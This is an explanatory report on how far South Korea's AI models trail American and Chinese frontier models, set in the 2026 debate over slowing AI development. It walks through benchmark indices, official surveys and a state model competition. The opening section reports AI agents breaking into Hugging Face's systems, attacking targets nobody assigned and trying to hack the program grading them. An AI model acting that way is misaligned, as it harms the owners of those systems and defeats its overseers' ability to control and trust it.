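# South Korea's distance from the United States and China in advanced AI, and whether it is a reason not to slow down

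## What is the dispute about, and what does a reader need to know first?

South Korean companies build large general-purpose AI models, which answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Their best models are less capable than the best American and Chinese ones. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development of the most capable systems, and South Korea's government replied that a country still catching up is in no position to slow down. An argument followed, which Koreans call the pace-control debate (속도조절론). Much of it is about how far behind South Korea is and what follows from that.

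A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The definition includes a date because the standard keeps rising. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said in The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different." A follower is a country that builds its own general-purpose models but whose best model is behind the frontier. China is a follower by this definition because its best models trail the American ones, but Korean officials describe both countries as leaders to catch up with.

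### Amodei's call to slow down

The debate began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on his website. Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, which he believed had sharply accelerated progress since the summer. His second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that act on a computer with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more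 capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He conceded that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when others first proposed one. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous system might go wrong. They can learn more from current models. He thought that if a slowdown gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers spent that time on safety research, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He did not predict that his plan would gain that much time.

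The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this coordination to need government help, because it is legally difficult.
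3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

South Korea would join at the second step, as a democracy with its own model developers. Amodei attached conditions to the third step. He opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies. To prevent that, he backed restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

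In November, Amodei (2026) went further on domestic policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It rejected a stop or a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Who agreed and who did not

Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Musk named no policy in his reply. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed or doubted a coordinated slowdown, according to ETNews' *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026), a column by Lee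 Seong-yeob of Korea University.

The US and Chinese governments, whose consent matters most, were both hostile. President Trump blamed the warnings on "very negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to the essay's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and spoke of fearmongering. The Korea Times editorial *Seoul must weigh in on AI risks* reported both replies and urged South Korea to review its own safeguards.

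Some critics shared Amodei's worry but distrusted his remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that Anthropic was ahead in that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considered even the safety standard that Anthropic wants its rivals to match "woefully inadequate". The suspicion about commercial motives matters for South Korea because a rule written by the leading companies can protect their lead. A Korean industry source told Segye Ilbo that permanent evaluation and similar duties could become an institutional barrier for firms already short of capital, talent and computing power.

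### What AGI and restraint mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI proclaimed an "AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* (정, 2026). Lee's column in ETNews agreed, citing, among other results, a score of 99.9% under the most favourable conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. A score on one kind of reasoning does not show whether a model matches people across most intellectual work. There is no agreed test for AGI, so nobody can measure a country's distance from it directly, and comparisons rely on proxies such as test scores, the release dates of comparable models and expert opinion.

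Korean officials use the term "AGI" loosely. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote of countries that have secured "frontier AI capability close to AGI" in a post quoted at length in 안 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'*. He fears that Korea will lack a frontier model, whether or not anyone would call it AGI.

Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or halting the development of more capable models, either alone or by agreement with others. People in this debate have four different measures in mind, with different drawbacks.

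**Halting training** means that a developer stops making more capable models altogether, for a fixed time or until it meets some condition. Amodei says explicitly that he is not asking for this, although people in the Korean debate sometimes argue as if he were. Kim Jin-hyung, an emeritus professor at KAIST, a science and technology university, told Segye Ilbo that South Korea, as a country trying to catch up, would find it hard to follow the big companies if they stopped completely.

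**Slowing training** means that developers keep making stronger models but take longer over each advance, so that evaluators can examine one model before the next arrives. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as control over when AIs above a specified capability level come into existence within a given jurisdiction. Under that definition, a country whose models are far below the specified level could carry on much as before.

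**Delaying release** means that the developer trains the model but holds it back from the public. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but said that companies could withhold new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The developer loses sales during the delay but still learns how to build the model and can use it internally. Accidents also remain possible during training and testing; the Hugging Face attack happened during a test.

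**Limiting what a released model may do** means that its developer or the law restricts its uses, for instance by blocking help with cyberattacks or requiring human approval in sensitive work. Another Korean industry source told Segye Ilbo that rules should vary with a model's use and level of risk rather than impose one speed on everyone. Bae's position is close to this. He refuses to slow development but, in the same post, asks for brakes that work against the risks.

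A developer that accepts limits on use can still train as fast as its chips allow, so a government can support strict safety rules and reject a slowdown without contradicting itself. The claim that South Korea should not slow down therefore addresses only part of what Amodei and his supporters proposed.

### The Korean developers and the state competition

Most of South Korea's leading developers have taken part in the sovereign foundation model project, a government competition for domestic teams. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other firms can adapt to particular jobs. The government launched the project in June 2025 to give the country AI capabilities under its own control, and set a target of at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It gives the selected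 teams computing power and data, and eliminates some of them after periodic evaluations.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the competition, counts a model as sovereign only if the team itself designs the architecture, builds the data and trains the model. The team may use open-source components, but it must reset the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) and train from there. Adapting a foreign model does not qualify. For national security reasons, the ministry also wants the country to be able to improve and operate the model independently, as ZDNet Korea's *K-AI 국가대표 대결 '3파전'으로…패자부활전 변수* explains.

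In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, each a consortium under a lead company. A sixth joined later.

| Lead company | What it is | Model in the August 2026 evaluation | Standing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | Research arm of the LG conglomerate | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Competing |
| SK Telecom | Mobile phone operator | A.X K2 | Competing |
| Upstage | AI start-up | Solar Open2 | Competing |
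| Motif Technologies | AI start-up, joined in February 2026 | Motif 3 | Out since August 2026 |
| Naver Cloud | Cloud computing arm of the internet company Naver | None | Out since January 2026 |
| NC AI | AI company of the games publisher NCSoft | None | Out since January 2026 |

The first evaluation, on 15 January 2026, eliminated two teams instead of the planned one. LG AI Research came first on all three components: standard tests, expert judgement and user judgement. Naver Cloud finished among the top four on points, but the ministry ruled that its model's weights did not meet the independence requirement, as ZDNet Korea's *LG AI연구원·SK텔레콤·업스테이지, 'K-AI' 1차 평가 통과* (2026) reports. NC AI finished outside the top four. The ministry then opened one extra place to all companies, including the two it had eliminated, and a consortium led by Motif won it in February.

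On 18 August the ministry announced the results of the second evaluation, which eliminated Motif. Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of difficult tests. That was the best score of the four and the highest of any model from outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. But standard tests counted for only 40 of the evaluation's 100 points. Experts awarded up to 35, based partly on each team's plans for spreading its model through industry. Users awarded up to 25, after 49 professional users and 185 members of the public tried the models, according to Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026). Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had shown outstanding technology but had scored somewhat lower on usability and applicability.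 First and last place were at most 5 points apart on any component.

Success in the competition is thus a poor guide to which Korean model is most capable. LG AI Research had the lowest test score of the four in August and still advanced (이, 2026, *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*). Any measure of the country's distance from the frontier has to include the teams that the ministry eliminated.

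LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are now in the project's third evaluation, which will leave two finalists in February 2027. The government plans a separate, larger frontier AI programme from March 2027 because it no longer believes that dividing chips among several competitors can produce a frontier model. In an interview transcribed in 안 (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and named the best Chinese models as the standard to approach. Bae now describes the older project as a way to spread AI through industry and public services and to bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use worldwide, which anyone can download, run and modify. That aim is more modest than reaching 95% of the frontier, and Choi Kyoung-jin recalled in The Korea Times that the project's original purpose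 was to build a frontier model.

### The top-three goal and the two arguments

Both programmes serve President Lee Jae Myung's aim of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates policy, invoked the same aim on 1 October when it rejected pace control. It reasoned that South Korea must pursue the United States and China while competing with the other contenders for third place, as 박 (2026) reports in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*. The aim doesn't specify how close South Korea must be to the two leaders. The ministry already placed the country third in August based on its test scores, and it could keep that rank while the first two pull away. Lee himself seems to have the distance in mind, since he warned at a groundbreaking ceremony for a data centre on 28 November that even a minimal lag could condemn the country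 to catching up forever, according to AiF's *В Южной Корее построят гигантский ИИ-комплекс за 90 миллиардов долларов* (2026), which cites the Yonhap news agency.

There are two arguments that South Korea's position is a reason not to slow down. The low-risk argument is that Korean models are too far behind the frontier to be dangerous, so restraint is unnecessary for them. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University came close to making it when he told Segye Ilbo that the big American companies' models probably exceed 10 trillion parameters (another word for weights) while Korean ones have yet to pass 1 trillion, so the two sides face different realities. The competition argument is that a follower loses more than it gains by slowing down, whatever the risks at the frontier. Bae relied on it when he refused to slow down. Both arguments depend on the size of the gap. The low-risk argument works only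 if the gap is wide, since a model only months behind a dangerous one may soon be able to do the same things. The competition argument works only if Korean developers could still close the gap, or at least keep it from growing, because otherwise they would have little to lose by slowing down.

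## How far behind do tests put Korean models?

In late August 2026 the best Korean model was probably nine to thirteen months behind the best American models and three to five months behind the best Chinese ones. These estimates combine two test indices and have a wide margin of error. A better-known figure, 5.9 months, comes from a 2025 Microsoft study, which measured an older Korean model and counted the months differently.

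### From a score to a number of months

A follower's lag is how long ago the frontier first reached the level of the follower's best current model. If the best Korean model does as well today as the best American model did a year ago, the lag is 12 months. Catch-up time is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier level. The lag depends on how fast the leader improved in the past, while catch-up time is a forecast that depends on how fast the follower will improve.

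There are two ways to turn a test score into a lag. The look-up method finds the date when a frontier model first reached the follower's current score and counts the months since. The division method divides the gap between the frontier's score and the follower's by the number of points the frontier gains in a year.

The Epoch Capabilities Index suits both methods because it puts old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how outdated the models in academic studies are, reports that the April 2026 edition of the index used about 1,470 results for some 165 models, or roughly nine per model.

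Suppose a follower's best model scores 150. OpenAI released GPT-5, the first model at that level, on 7 August 2025. By September 2026 the frontier stood at 167, so the look-up method gives a lag of 13 months. For the division method, the difference is 17 points, and at a gain of 15 points a year:

(167 − 150) ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 13.6 months

Epoch AI now puts the gain at 14 points a year since September 2024, which makes it 14.6 months.

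The methods agree here because the frontier has risen fairly steadily over the whole period, but over shorter stretches it moves in jumps. After GPT-5 it hardly moved until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153, on 18 November 2025. So by the look-up method, a follower at 150 in early September 2026 was 13 months behind, while a follower at 151 was nine and a half months behind. By the division method, that one-point difference amounts to less than a month.

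Uncertainty in the scores matters even more. Epoch gives Inkling, a model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, a score of 148.7, with a 90% interval from 145.8 to 150.6. The frontier passed the bottom of that interval in April 2025 and the top in November 2025, so the date of the matching frontier model is uncertain by seven months, and a published lag of "5.9 months" is much less precise than it looks.

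An estimate of the lag also needs a date. A follower's lag grows by a month every month until it releases a new model, then shrinks, so it is smallest on the day of a release.

Estimating catch-up time requires a guess about how fast the follower will improve. A follower 17 points behind needs about ten months to reach the leader's current score if it improves by 20 points a year, and about twenty months if it improves by 10. By then the leader will have improved too. If the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower 20, the gap shrinks by only 6 points a year, and the follower needs almost three years to draw level.

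### Microsoft's 5.9 months

The *AI Diffusion Report*, published at the end of October 2025 by Microsoft's think tank, the AI Economy Institute, found that only seven countries, including South Korea, had a model among the world's top 200. With GPT-5 as the frontier, it put China less than six months behind the United States, while Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind.

South Korea's entry was EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG AI Research. Microsoft put it 5.9 months behind the leading model, with a score of 0.824 on its Frontier Index, which measures how close a country's best model is to the leading one. DeepSeek V3.1, the Chinese entry, was 5.3 months behind. Microsoft reprocessed the testing company Artificial Analysis's results on seven benchmarks rather than running its own tests, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS* (2025). The benchmarks included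 SciCode and LiveCodeBench for programming, and MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam for knowledge. KMJournal (2025) lists the skills they covered as coding, knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and retrieving information, and puts France 7 months behind and the United Kingdom 7.7.

Judging by its DeepSeek figure, Microsoft appears to have measured the lag on the day the follower's model came out, which makes the lag look shorter. According to The Asia Business Daily, the DeepSeek model came out in September 2025 and performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, which had come out a little over five months earlier, in April. EXAONE 4.0 was older than the DeepSeek model and already ranked 11th in the world on Artificial Analysis' list in July 2025, as The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models* (2025) reported. If Microsoft measured its lag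 the same way, the frontier model it matched came out in about January 2025, and the lag had grown to about nine months by the time the study was published.

Korean officials and executives read the figure as the time South Korea needs to catch up. Lim Woohyung, the head of LG AI Research, told The Asia Business Daily that South Korea could have a model that performs as well as GPT-5 within six months. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon, who led the development of EXAONE 4.0 before joining the government, wrote that the country was 5.9 months away from GPT-5's level, according to KMJournal. Microsoft's figure does not support either statement, because it measures how long ago the best models were at EXAONE 4.0's level.

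LG's next model, K-EXAONE, did not match the forecast. The Korea Times (2026) reported that it scored 32 on Artificial Analysis' index in January 2026 and ranked seventh among open-weight models. Only three of the top ten were American, so at least three of the six models ahead of K-EXAONE were Chinese. Epoch AI scored no Chinese model from that time above 147, which suggests that K-EXAONE was still some way below GPT-5's 150.

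The 5.9-month figure dates from 2025 and does not measure how far behind South Korea is now. Since then, LG has replaced the tested model twice, and the frontier has risen by 17 points on Epoch's scale.

### Third place in August 2026

Korean newspapers attribute the newest ranking to "AAII", the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which Motif 3 had led the four teams in the government's August evaluation. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reported for the newspaper Edaily that Artificial Analysis announced on X on 26 August 2026 that South Korea held a clear third place behind the United States and China. Artificial Analysis credited domestic talent, public investment and the incentives of the government's competition.

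The table compares the Korean scores from August with American and Chinese scores from Artificial Analysis' 17 July post, *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The top American score instead comes from Money Today's article on the August ranking, *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Country | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top American model in August | Anthropic | United States | 63 |
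| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | United States | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | United States | 59 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 57 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z AI | China | 51 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | South Korea | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage | South Korea | 42 |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | South Korea | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | South Korea | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | South Korea | 31 |

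Money Today names Claude Opus 4.6 as the top American model. This is probably a mistake, because the later Claude Opus 4.8 had only 56 points in July. The top model is more likely to be Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July.

The comparison also depends on the July and August scores coming from the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, and scores usually drop when it does. *K-EXAONE*, a page by Opper, which sells access to models, lists the January K-EXAONE at 14.4 on one version of the index, less than half the 32 points that LG reported. The August scores are from version 4.1.1. The July post doesn't give a version, but Motif 3's August rank, tenth in the world and fourth among open-weight models, is consistent with the July scale.

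South Korea's third place rests partly on its number of capable developers. Four Korean companies scored above 30, and Money Today interpreted the ranking as recognition of that breadth. Kim reported that Ha Jeong-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, said South Korea had overtaken the United States in open-weight models and ranked second in the world. The claim is plausible because the strongest American models are not open. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, also found Motif 3 comfortably ahead of Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which they considered the two best American open models. But comparing only open models does not measure South Korea's distance from the frontier, because it leaves out the leaders' best models.

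Across all models, the best Korean score was 16 points below the best American one and 10 below the best Chinese one. Kan and colleagues argue that a gap of ten points or more on this index has almost always meant a step change in capability, citing the move from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5. But Artificial Analysis' own July scores put those two models only four points apart, so the rule is looser than they suggest.

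### The lag behind each leader

The index gives only a minimum lag. Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were the only developers with a model scoring 51 or above before June 2026. OpenAI's strongest release before then was GPT-5.5, on 23 April, so American developers had passed Motif 3's 47 points at least four months before the August ranking. GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to score 51 in mid-June, so the lag behind China was at least two months. Both countries may have passed 47 points well before those dates.

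Dividing the score difference by the yearly gain does not help much here. The top American score rose from 56 in late May to 63 in late August. At that rate, 28 points a year, the 16-point difference equals about seven months. But three months is too short a period to estimate a yearly rate, especially since these three happened to include several big releases.

Epoch's scale has a longer history, but Epoch AI lists no Korean model among those released up to the end of July 2026. It does list models that stood just above and just below Motif 3 in the other index. Inkling, which scored lower than Motif 3 there, has 148.7 on Epoch's scale, and GLM-5.2, which scored higher, has 152.0. If Epoch's tests would rank the three in the same order, Motif 3 belongs somewhere between those two values, close to the 150 of the worked example. The look-up method then gives these lags on 26 August 2026:

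| If Motif 3's Epoch score were | First American model at that level | Lag behind the United States | First Chinese model at that level | Lag behind China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 12.6 months | Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 | 4.9 months |
| 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 9.2 months | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 3.3 months |

This estimate assumes that both indices rank models in the same order, which is only roughly true. Epoch scores Qwen3.7-Max above GLM-5.2, but on Artificial Analysis's index no Chinese model reached 51 until GLM-5.2 came out, a month after Qwen3.7-Max. Motif 3 could therefore fall outside the range.

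The division method gives a longer lag behind China than the look-up method does. Between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, the best Chinese score on Epoch's scale rose by 17.6 points, or about 12 a year. If Motif 3 belongs at 150 on that scale, it was 7.3 points below Kimi K3, or a little over seven months behind. The lag is longer because Kimi K3 was a large jump. Chinese models were close to Motif 3's level in the spring but well past it by the time Motif 3 appeared.

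By the look-up method, South Korea's lag behind the United States is two to four times as long as its lag behind China. The best Chinese models, which Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung chose as the standard to approach, are therefore a much easier target than the American frontier.

It also allows a check on the autumn 2025 forecast. If Motif 3 is at about GPT-5's level, South Korea reached that level in July 2026, nearly nine months after Microsoft's study rather than the forecast six. Motif 3 was made by a start-up with fewer than 30 people and is unrelated to the model that Microsoft measured.

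These results cover only one Korean developer. K-EXAONE 2.0, from a team still in the government's competition, scored 16 points below Motif 3, the same gap as between Motif 3 and the top American model. The August figures are also getting old. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it only second in the world at the time.

### What the scores miss

**Unreleased models.** Public indices cover only models that outsiders can use, and the leading American developers do not always release a model as soon as it is ready. Kan and colleagues report that the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable 5 and that GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were also delayed. If a developer holds back a finished model for three months, the true lag behind that developer is three months longer than the measured one. Korean teams in the state competition are less able to hold models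 back because they must submit them for evaluation at every round. A slowdown that only delayed releases would shrink the measured gap, while American developers would keep the same lead inside their laboratories.

**Long autonomous tasks.** Edaily reports that the index combines nine tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, which consist of expert-level questions, and Terminal-Bench, in which a model works through a computer's command line. Some of these tests involve several steps, but in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points* (Kim, 2026), a member of a National AI Strategy Committee subcommittee said that the tests still could not fully assess how well an AI agent does real work. Such work can take many rounds of searching, checking and acting, and is slow and expensive to test.

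Rankings can change when tasks get longer. In July, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's separate private test of long office projects, although it was two points behind on the main index. Opper's listed results for the January K-EXAONE suggest that exam-style tests can make a trailing model look closer to the leaders than it is. The model answered 84% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro and 90% on a mathematics competition, but scored only 23% on a hard version of Terminal-Bench and 0% on GDPval, a test of tasks from people's jobs. Microsoft's study relied heavily on exam-style tests, so it may have understated the gap in practical work. Motif 3 fits this pattern less well, since coding and agent tasks in finance were among its strengths, according to Kim.

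**Tuning to the tests.** A developer can raise a model's score by training it on material similar to the tests, without improving it much at anything else. *Frontier Lag* lists knowledge of the tests during training and the bunching of scores at the frontier among the limits of every such index. Korean teams had an unusual incentive to tune because the Artificial Analysis score counted for 25 of the 100 points in the government's August evaluation. Another 15 points came from a state agency's confidential tests, which are harder to prepare for.

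Motif 3 aroused suspicion because it came first on the tests but last with both the experts and the users. Kan and colleagues concede that someone could argue the company had tuned its model, but they don't think that would justify last place. The expert and user scores are poor evidence of tuning, because the experts were partly judging the companies' plans and the users knew whose model they were trying, which may have helped the famous companies. Nobody has shown that Motif tuned its model to the index. If it did, the best Korean model is further behind than the estimates above suggest.

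An index score doesn't account for a model's size or cost. Motif 3, far smaller than the leading American models, has 314 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them at a time, according to Money Today. Kan and colleagues estimate that the computing power for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million. A company that gets within a year of the frontier on that budget may know more about building models than its score suggests. With more chips, it could perhaps catch up in less time than it is now behind. But size alone does not produce a good model. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters and A.X K2 has 692 billion, more than twice as many as Motif 3, and both scored far lower.

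Artificial Analysis measures models' ability in different languages separately from its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For a government office or bank that works in Korean, a Korean model may therefore be closer to the frontier than it is in the overall scores. That would help Korean developers find customers, but it has little bearing on whether their models could carry out a cyberattack or speed up AI research.

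## Why do official surveys say two years when tests say months?

The South Korean government's latest technology assessment puts the country 2.1 years behind the United States in AI, about twice the lag that tests suggest for the best Korean model. For the assessment, experts judged the whole field of AI as it stood in 2024 and estimated how long South Korea would need to catch up, whereas the test-based lag compares a single model with earlier American ones.

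### The government's two-year figure

The Framework Act on Science and Technology requires the government to assess the country's technological level every two years, and the Ministry of Science and ICT reports the results. KISTEP, a state institute that evaluates research programmes, was carrying out the assessments as of 2014 (이, 홍 and 김, 2014). The latest edition uses 2024 as its reference year, but newspapers did not report its results until 22 February 2026.

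The assessment compares South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and the European Union on 136 technologies, from construction to software. Fifty of these are classed as strategic, across twelve areas that include AI. 신 reports in *중국에 더 밀린 한국, 이차전지도 1위 내줬다…격차 더 벌어져* that the assessors analysed papers and patents and surveyed 1,180 experts. If each expert judged only one technology, there were fewer than nine experts per technology on average.

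In an earlier edition, summarised in IITP's *4차 산업혁명을 선도하는 주요 기술 대상 기술수준평가 및 기술수준 향상방안*, analysts first studied trends, papers and patents, and experts then answered a Delphi survey in two rounds. A Delphi survey repeats the same questions so that experts can revise their answers and move towards agreement. 이 and colleagues explain that this keeps a few authorities from dominating, although it is hard to get experts to take part actively. Because the experts can revise their answers towards agreement, agreement in the second round is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently.

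The experts estimate a technology level, as a percentage of the leading country's, and a gap in years. For AI, the 2024 results were:

| Country | Level (United States = 100%) | Gap with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| China | 93.0% | 0.9 years |
| South Korea | 80.6% | 2.1 years |

The 80.6% does not come from tests, unlike the similar 0.824 that Microsoft's study calculated for EXAONE 4.0 from benchmark scores. The 80.6% also doesn't show how close South Korea is to the sovereign foundation model project's 95% target, which refers to model performance.

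A percentage also can't be converted into years at a fixed rate. In semiconductors and displays, the same assessment put China slightly closer than South Korea to the leader's level (91.5% against 91.2%) but slightly further behind in years (0.8 against 0.7). The results also depend on which technologies are assessed. When South Korea's level in information technology and software fell in the 2022 edition, the ministry blamed large changes to the list of technologies, according to the Asia Business Daily's *The US Leads in Technology Level... EU, Japan, China Follow*.

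The 2.1 years are an estimate of the time needed to reach the American level. 권, in *이차전지마저 밀렸다”… 한·중 기술 격차 더 벌어져*, and KBS World's *韩中主要技术水平差距进一步拉大 二次电池被反超* both describe such figures as predicted catch-up times. Newspaper headlines usually call them a gap, which sounds like a measurement of the past.

The assessment predates the government's model competition and every Korean model that the previous section compared. The Asia Business Daily's *Current Status of South Korea’s Robot Software Competitiveness* (2026) reported that some analysts thought South Korea might have narrowed the gap since 2024 but that China would have done so too. The next edition should cover 2026 and, if it takes as long to appear as this one did, will come out in early 2028.

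### The minister's 1.3 years

A year before those results appeared, the government was using a smaller figure. In February 2025 Yoo Sang-im, then science minister, told a National Assembly committee that South Korea was 1.3 years behind the United States in AI and a year behind Europe, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Korean AI Technology One Year Behind Europe... Radical Support Needed"*. The figure for Europe looks like a mistake. A government plan from the same month, which 박 reproduced, put China 0.9 years behind the United States, Europe 1.0, South Korea 1.3 and Japan 1.5. Those figures put South Korea about four months behind Europe.

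The plan took these numbers from a separate survey by IITP, a state agency that plans and evaluates research in information technology. *우리나라 및 주요국 인공지능(AI) 기술수준의 최근 변화 추이 (2023년 조사 기준)* (봉, 2024) explains that IITP carried out the survey in 2023, with 2022 as the reference year, and published it in early 2024. Yoo was therefore quoting an estimate of the gap as it stood more than two years earlier. The survey for 2021 had given South Korea the same gap of 1.3 years, according to 소프트웨어정책연구소, a software policy institute.

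OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of 2022, so the estimate is of little use for judging the large general-purpose models at issue now. IITP's experts put South Korea 1.3 years behind the United States in learning intelligence, 1.5 years in single intelligence and 1.0 year in composite intelligence. None of the three categories they used for AI is specifically about general-purpose models.

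According to 봉, IITP defines the gap as the time a country is expected to need to reach the level the leader had reached when the survey was taken. This is more precise than the newspapers' descriptions of the ministry's definition, and it means the 1.3 years are a catch-up time too.

The estimates of 1.3 years in 2022 and 2.1 years in 2024 come from different surveys, which divided up the field differently, so they don't show that South Korea lost almost ten months. The percentages seem to show the same decline, since IITP had put South Korea at 88.9% of the American level, but they aren't comparable either. In the ministry's own series, South Korea's gap in information technology and software as a whole shrank by 0.3 years over the same period, to 1.7 years.

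Official survey results also differ outside AI. In 2023 KEIT, a state agency, asked 2,722 experts about industrial technologies and found South Korea 0.9 years behind the United States, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Korean Industrial Technology Level 0.9 Years Behind the US*. The ministry's assessment for 2024 found a gap of 2.8 years across all the technologies it covered. These included quantum technology, where South Korea was at 67.8% of the American level, and aerospace, where it was at 59.3%. Much of the difference between the two results is probably because the experts were judging different technologies.

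### Copying and inventing

In March 2026, Shin Jin-woo, a professor at KAIST's graduate school of AI, told The Korea Herald that people often exaggerate the technology gap. He said it is closer to half a year when judged by "the time required to absorb and reproduce publicly released technologies", according to The Star's *South Korea has five years to act on AI gap with China*.

Shin was talking mainly about China. He reasoned that many Chinese models are open, so Korean developers can study them and quickly reproduce the main advances. His estimate agrees fairly well with the test scores of August 2026, by which the best Korean model was three to seven months behind the best Chinese ones, depending on the method. His estimate is much less informative about the distance from the United States, whose strongest models are not open.

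Even against China, the time needed to copy an advance is only part of the lag. If a Chinese developer publishes a method three months after first using it, and a Korean team needs six months to reproduce it, the Korean team is nine months behind. It would fall further behind if Chinese developers published later or stopped publishing, even if it copied just as quickly.

The estimate also depends on what counts as reproducing a model. A Korean company can download and run a Chinese open-weight model on the day it comes out. The company then has the model's capabilities but has not shown that it could build such a model. Shin saw the dispute over open-source material in the government's competition as an attempt to settle what distinguishes sovereign development from adoption.

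The ministry's assessment put South Korea 1.2 years behind China in AI, more than twice Shin's estimate. Copying may account for part of the difference. A Korean team that learns from a published Chinese model can raise its own test scores within months, but this doesn't give South Korea the researchers, papers and patents that led to the Chinese advance. Shin distinguished matching China's performance from leading an industry. He thought China's main strength was that its companies quickly put unfinished technology to use and apply what they learn to the next generation.

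The low-risk argument against slowing down has to rely on what Korean models can do, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether its developer invented or copied the methods used to build it. The competition argument depends partly on originality, because a country that only copies can stay close behind the leaders but cannot overtake them.

### Counting notable models

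South Korea looks stronger in Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on AI. The 2026 edition lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which rose from fourth place the year before to third. Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each, according to The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models, securing top spot* (2026).

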